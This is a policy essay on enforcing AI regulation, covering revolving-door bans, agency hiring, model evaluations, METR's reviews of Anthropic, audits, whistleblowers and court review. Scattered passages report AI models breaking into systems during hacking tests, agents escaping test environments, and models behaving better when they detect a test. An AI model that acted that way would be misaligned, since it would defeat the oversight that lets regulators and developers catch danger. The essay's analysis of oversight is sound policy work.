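Evidence from the American states gives the objection more support. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. They were also less likely to take private jobs afterwards, so the laws achieved their immediate aim, although the states may have differed in other ways. Law and Long (2012) used the different dates on which states passed their laws to look for effects on electricity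 prices. Industrial prices dipped temporarily, while household and commercial prices did not change. On this evidence the public lost some expertise and got little in return, although prices are a crude measure of a regulator's performance.

The most recent study, *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026), compared U.S. states before and after they restricted lobbying by former state legislators. The share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. The number of new candidates per race fell by about 15%, and more incumbents ran unopposed. The drop in new candidates was larger among moderates and independents, perhaps because people with strong convictions care less about a later salary. The results on candidates' education were mixed, and the paper cites an Italian study in which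 restrictions led to better-educated politicians. As evidence of a benefit, it cites a finding that municipal bonds became simpler when states restricted the later jobs of the officials who issue them, which suggests that the banks selling the bonds had less influence.

A similar loss of moderates may occur in agencies that rely on public spirit to make up for low pay. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) found that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one among 4,500 SEC staff, and attributed this to who wants to work in public service. An AI agency that paid badly and banned later jobs might end up with staff who strongly distrust the labs.

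The objection therefore has some force, but none of these studies covers engineers who could triple their pay by leaving.

### The price of a one-year ban

Suppose an engineer could earn £300,000 a year at a lab but takes a £90,000 job at an enforcement agency for five years. A rule then makes her wait a year before she can join a lab, and she doesn't work during that year. The table leaves out tax, shares and pay rises.

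| Rule | Total cost to her | Extra cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | £1,050,000 | £0 |
| One-year ban without pay | £1,350,000 | £0 |
| One-year ban on her government salary | £1,260,000 | £90,000 |
| One-year ban on a lab salary | £1,050,000 | £300,000 |

Most of her loss comes from the five years of lower pay, but the unpaid ban is still equivalent to cutting her government pay by £60,000 a year. Paid leave at her government salary reduces the equivalent cut to £42,000 a year. The leave adds a fifth to what the agency spends on her salary over the five years, but the agency pays for it only when someone wants to join a lab. If one in three recruits does, the leave costs an average of £30,000 per recruit. That looks like good value if it persuades able people to apply.

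The same ban affects someone who plans a short stay much more. If she stays for two years, an unpaid ban is equivalent to a pay cut of £150,000 a year, more than her whole salary. AI specialists are likely to want short stays, and a year away from the field would also leave their knowledge out of date. An agency could instead set shorter bans for people who serve for less time, though a very short ban would do little to weaken her contacts.

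A one-year ban on working for a lab won't prevent a large implicit bribe, since the lab could easily pay an official enough later to make up for the wait. The ban is more useful against the everyday temptation to stay on good terms with a likely employer, and against the advantage a lab gains by hiring someone with recent contacts inside the agency.

### Hiring from the labs

People from industry can be very good enforcers. Blann's *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?* found that regional directors with a background in finance ran more efficient and more consequential investigations. An agency that hires from labs needs rules for when staff join as well as for when they leave.

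The simplest safeguard is recusal, staying out of any matter that involves a former employer. Khuzami recused himself from matters affecting Deutsche Bank, which had paid him nearly $4 million in his last three years there. Critics replied that his staff still had to report to him and might hesitate to uncover something that embarrassed him. Recusal therefore works better for an ordinary investigator than for the head of an agency.

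Recusal also works better in an industry with many firms. An engineer from one of three leading labs would have to avoid perhaps a third of the agency's most important work, and she could still help her old lab by being harsh with its rivals. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* notes that American officials must also recuse themselves from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. If there are only a few labs, an engineer who is talking to two of them might have very little left to do.

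Shares need a stricter rule than recusal, because an official who is recused from one lab's cases but owns its shares can still profit when the agency restricts a competitor. The agency can require new staff to sell their shares in every AI developer before they start. American officials who have to sell can postpone the capital gains tax, which removes one reason to refuse. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell, so the agency may have to keep a recruit off all frontier cases until she finds a buyer.

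Unvested shares are a harder problem. Labs usually hand over shares in stages, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. If the engineer in the example gave up £500,000 in shares, the cost of her five years in government would rise by almost half. The lab could let her keep them, as some American banks have done for executives who went into government, but the regulated company would then be giving a large sum to its future regulator. The government might do better to compensate such recruits for part of the loss itself, so that they at least wouldn't owe the lab anything.

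Secondments from labs avoid the problem of lost shares but create a worse conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from a lab knows she will return to it, so she should not work on enforcement at all. Seconding a researcher from a university is much safer, provided that no lab funds her research.

Universities are probably the best source of technical staff for the AI Office. Transformer judged the office's salaries decent by academic standards, and its first safety recruits included a researcher from Oxford and people from Google and the UK institute. The office also values experience of enforcing competition, data protection and cybersecurity law, where people learn to build cases that hold up in court. But its contract posts are open only to EU citizens, which rules out most people who have worked at American and British labs. The UK institute may be able to hire applicants of any nationality.

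Congress is considering a small exception to federal pay limits. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would let it hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, according to PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. Fifteen experts at $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year, out of the $20 million the bill authorises. A $200,000 salary would still be well below the bottom of Anthropic's range for its San Francisco job. The higher salaries could take these experts over the threshold for the one-year contact ban, so some might ask for lower pay. The bill gives the centre no enforcement powers, so the experts could advise an enforcer but not make its decisions.

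### An expert who may leave, or a loyal official who can't judge the evidence

Some critics of the revolving door prefer career officials who never want to work for a lab. Whether that is wise depends on how much those officials understand. The accurate enforcer in the earlier example punished 50% of violators and 5% of compliant labs, which produced a deterrent of €270 million, more than the €200 million gain from violating.

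Suppose that she is an expert who wants a job at a lab, and that she lets off one in five of the violators she would otherwise have punished. The deterrent falls to €210 million, and the lab still complies. Now suppose that a completely loyal official can't follow the technical evidence well, and so punishes 35% of violators and 15% of compliant labs. Her deterrent is only €120 million, so the lab breaks the rule. If she could not tell the two apart at all, the deterrent would be zero whatever the fine. (These numbers are invented, and an expert who let off one in four would also fail to deter the lab.)

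This favours accepting some risk of leniency in return for expertise, as long as the agency can limit the leniency. The least burdensome way to do so is to bar staff from joining the labs they investigated. General bans are harder to justify without paid leave, because they restrict honest and dishonest officials alike.

However, an expert's contract may end before the case does. Under the draft EU rules, the Commission could have up to ten years to impose a fine, while its new contract staff must leave within six. By the time a lab's lawyers challenge the evidence in court, the specialist who understood it may be working for that lab. The Commission could keep some of that knowledge by opening permanent posts to its best contract staff, which would cost far less than matching a lab's salary.

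## Technical capacity and checks on the enforcer's judgment

An agency can pay its specialists well and still know very little about a model. If the specialists can't test the model themselves, they have to rely on the lab's own account, and a lab that has broken a rule will word that account carefully to avoid revealing it.

Even a company's honest account of its own incidents can be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records containing a fourth break-in, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Nobody has shown bad faith,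 but an agency that relied on the July disclosure would have missed one of the four incidents.

Labs also interpret what they report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later retreated from that explanation.

Relying on the lab's account can also hurt a lab that has judged the risk correctly. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed after considering other evidence, including its own tests of the model.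 An agency with only the company's paperwork could have mistaken the weak argument for a wrong conclusion and accused Anthropic of understating the danger.

Suppose that the paperwork looks bad for 40% of violators and 20% of compliant labs. A proper test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of compliant labs, regardless of their paperwork. The agency fines every lab it finds at fault €600 million, and as before, a lab complies only if the deterrent is at least €200 million.

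| What the agency does | Violators punished | Compliant labs punished | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by documents alone | 40% | 20% | €120m |
| Tests only the labs that look bad on paper | 32% | 2% | €180m |
| Also tests one in four of the others | 44% | 4% | €240m |
| Tests every lab | 80% | 10% | €420m |

Testing only labs that look suspicious almost eliminates wrongful penalties, but a violator with good paperwork never faces a test, so the lab still breaks the rule. With these invented numbers, surprise tests of about one in twelve of the labs that look fine would be enough to deter it.

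The AI Act lets the AI Office run an evaluation when a lab's documents are inadequate, so the office could easily end up testing only labs it already suspects. But the Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which suggests that the office doesn't have to wait for an alert.

### Who would do the testing

Two units of the AI Office would do most of this work. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives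 71 for the two units together. The small differences probably reflect people joining and leaving.

The roughly 40 contract posts planned for 2027 would bring the two units to about 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The shortfall from that number could be more than 50, because the two units may also have other work. The office's duties are also growing. It now supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms.

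The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's staff figures include lawyers and policy officers, so the UK institute probably has far more people who can test a model.

The AI Office can also call on the Scientific Panel and on its chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. Both should help it avoid embarrassing technical mistakes. But most of the panel's members have other jobs, and few could spend three months on one lab.

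Three months is a realistic estimate. METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. If the AI Office did an assessment of that size every year for each of four kinds of risk at each of nine developers, it would need about 22 people working on nothing else, which is more than half of the AI safety team. For four developers it would need ten. These figures support the view of Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

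Some of the work involves too many records for staff to read. A first scan of Anthropic's 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, which the company gave to its own model, Claude, to review. If everyone in the AI Office's two units read 100 records a day, they would need about six years to read those 9.2 million. The office will therefore need a model, and if it borrows one from the lab it is investigating, it will again be relying on that lab.

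### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a lab released a model without properly testing whether it could break into computer networks.

1. The office demands the lab's test records under Article 91. A lawyer has to word the request so that it survives a challenge. An engineer who has run such tests will know to ask for the raw logs and the abandoned tests as well as the final report.
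2. A structured dialogue about the lab's testing and safeguards may follow. The office needs someone who can recognise an answer that avoids the question, and someone to keep a full record.
3. Under Article 92 the office, or an expert it appoints from the Scientific Panel, gets access to the model and tests it. Security specialists build realistic targets, and machine-learning engineers try to draw out everything the model can do.
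4. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the office can require safeguards or a restriction on sales under Article 93. Engineers have to judge which safeguard would work, and lawyers have to judge whether a milder one would be enough.
5. If the Commission wants to fine the lab, its litigators have to turn the test into evidence that will stand up in court.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The public version of a model will usually refuse to hack anything, so testing only that version could clear a model that is dangerous without its filters. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The opposite mistake is to remove every safeguard and then blame the lab for what the model does. The result depends on testing the right version under the right conditions, and the lab knows more about both than the tester does.

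Access to the model also wouldn't have revealed everything that went wrong in the summer's escapes, because part of the failure lay in how the labs set up and monitored their test environments. To investigate that, the office has to examine the labs' records and interview their staff.

### What access changed at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of how much access helps a reviewer, because METR could compare what the company published with what it kept private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But examples the company had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence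 did, and they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

An enforcer needs to know whether a model is contained by good monitoring or only by its own lack of ability. Good monitoring might also contain next year's model, but a lack of ability offers no protection once models improve.

The gap was similar when METR looked at how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The public report said that AI had sped the work up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. With the private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.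 Someone who had read only the public version would have had less reason to check whether they had.

Access therefore made METR more worried in these two reviews and less worried in the one about Opus 4.6. This is consistent with access reducing both kinds of error, but three reviews of one lab by one evaluator are weak evidence.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that it was protecting information that could help other developers, is believable, but outsiders now have to take METR's word. METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

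The terms of access have changed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for METR and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the lab. In the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it would demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. For the November assessment, however, METR says the company could redact any non-public information.

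*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are too close to the labs, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some lab employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

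The criticism is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas the AI Office can demand evidence without the lab's consent. But METR did publish conclusions that embarrassed the company, and it may hear things an enforcer never would. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues, and few engineers would be as frank with an official who could fine their employer.

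### Rotating the inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Inspectors who stay at one firm for years risk the cultural capture that Kwak described.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them on after seven years at most. Rotation mainly reduces missed violations. It breaks up friendships between inspectors and plant staff, and it gives inspectors a reason not to leave awkward problems unresolved, because a successor will soon read their files.

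A seven-year posting would be far too long at an AI lab, where the staff, models and methods may all change within two years. But very short postings also cause problems, because a new inspector doesn't know where to look. A lab could exploit this by answering each inspector's questions slowly until the next one arrives. A lenient inspector can protect herself from her successor's scrutiny by keeping few notes. With so few labs, rotation may also just introduce her to all of her possible employers.

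Rotating inspectors does nothing about leniency at headquarters. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for an inspection by a certain date, but the agency let it run longer. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors had been working at the plant throughout, but the agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown in large part to spare the owner financial harm.

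### A second enforcer

A lenient official has more to fear if someone else can reopen the case. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks, and the federal examiners have lowered ratings about twice as often as the state examiners. The European Data Protection Board forced Ireland's regulator to impose fines it had not wanted to impose.

Whether a second enforcer improves deterrence depends on who it is. Suppose two enforcers examine the same lab, make mistakes independently, and can fine it only once between them. The table uses the captured, accurate and overreaching enforcers from the first example.

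| Enforcers | Violators punished | Compliant labs punished | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured alone | 20% | 5% | €90m |
| Captured, then accurate | 60% | 10% | €302m |
| Accurate alone | 50% | 5% | €270m |
| Accurate, then overreaching | 80% | 38% | €251m |

An accurate second enforcer more than makes up for a captured one. Adding an overreaching enforcer to an accurate one slightly weakens the deterrent and raises the average cost of complying from €30 million to about €230 million. A second enforcer therefore reduces missed violations but tends to increase wrongful enforcement. A legislature could limit the damage by allowing the second enforcer to reopen a case only on new evidence, or only within a year.

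The lab's best defence is to settle early with the more lenient enforcer and argue that the matter is closed, which the FRONTIER Act might make fairly easy. Two enforcers can also miss the same problems. If both rely on the same documents from the lab, their mistakes won't be independent, and most of the gain in the table will disappear.

### Audits that the lab pays for

From 2027, Illinois will require yearly outside audits, which can catch violations that an attorney general's office would not have the staff to look for. The audits can also protect a compliant lab, which can answer an accusation with a clean report from an auditor who has examined its systems.

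An auditor who upsets the client may lose the contract. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and suspiciously many readings were just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

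Illinois could copy much of this. Hecht and colleagues note that its law already charges developers fees to cover its administrative costs, so lawmakers could extend the fees to a fund that pays the auditors. Repeating a measurement is harder with AI, because whether a safety test was adequate is partly a matter of judgement. There are also few qualified auditors to select from at random, and some of them will know each other and the labs' staff.

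A lab can weaken an audit without corrupting anyone if it narrows the questions the audit covers, as in the outside review of OpenAI's escaped agents. An enforcer can also misuse an audit by treating a report that finds no problems as a reason not to investigate on her own.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a lab left out of its documents. The AI Office has separate channels for staff of AI providers, for companies that build on their models, and for the public. The Illinois law also protects whistleblowers.

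These channels mainly reduce missed violations. They also work against the bias in Leaver's model, because an official who ignores a tip knows that whoever sent it may go to a journalist next. But an employee with a grudge can trigger an investigation of a compliant lab, so the agency needs people who can check a technical allegation before it becomes a public accusation.

Labs have strong means of keeping employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to threaten departing employees' vested shares if they criticised it. It abandoned the practice after press reports. Even without such a clause, an employee whose savings are mostly in the lab's shares has a financial reason not to report it. If only five people knew about a skipped test, the lab may also guess who reported it.

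The SEC offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At the same percentages, New York's maximum fine of $3 million would yield an award of at most $900,000, which might not cover what a senior engineer stands to lose.

An enforcer who wants to be lenient can leave a tip uninvestigated. To make that harder, an agency could record every tip with a date and have its inspector general check what happened to a sample of them.

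### Reasons for closing a case

The SEC studies could not show which investigations officials had dropped, because the agency doesn't disclose them. If an enforcer had to publish her reasons for closing a case, rival labs, researchers and employees who know the facts could scrutinize the decision. This requirement, again, would mainly help prevent missed violations.

In EU merger control, the European Commission has to give reasons even when it approves a merger, and other companies can challenge the approval in court. In 2006 an EU court annulled the Commission's approval of a merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, after independent record companies complained that the reasoning was inadequate. The annulment forced the Commission to analyse the merger again, and it approved the deal a second time before a higher court overturned the 2006 judgment in 2008.

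An official can get around the rule by writing a paragraph of standard phrases or by never opening a case. The second method is a serious problem at the AI Office because the office's informal compliance dialogues need no closing decision if they never become cases. The European Commission expected these dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify after August. The duty to publish would therefore have to cover any dialogue in which officials had discussed a possible breach.

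Publication can also harm a compliant lab, since people may remember the suspicion but not the outcome. The agency could wait six months before publishing, or leave out the lab's name if the investigation had never become public. If it has to withhold trade secrets, it could do as METR does and state that it has left something out and whether the conclusion depends on the omitted material.

### What courts can review

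Judges are the main protection against wrongful enforcement. Courts mostly see the cases in which an enforcer may have been too harsh, because only labs that are fined will appeal. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act.

Courts can examine technical reasoning closely. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving computer makers unlawful rebates. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because it found the Commission's economic analysis incomplete, and the EU's highest court agreed in 2024, fifteen years after the fine. A guilty lab could use similarly long appeals to postpone its fine, and officials who fear such a defeat may bring only the safest cases.

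An enforcer can avoid judges by pressuring a lab without making a formal decision. A spokesman's warning or a leaked investigation can hurt a lab's business, and the lab may offer commitments just to end the matter. A court then sees the evidence only if someone challenges the deal.

When an AI evaluation reaches a court, the judges will have to decide whether a test run years earlier was sound. Nobody will be able to repeat the test unless the agency kept the exact settings and full results and required the lab to preserve the model.
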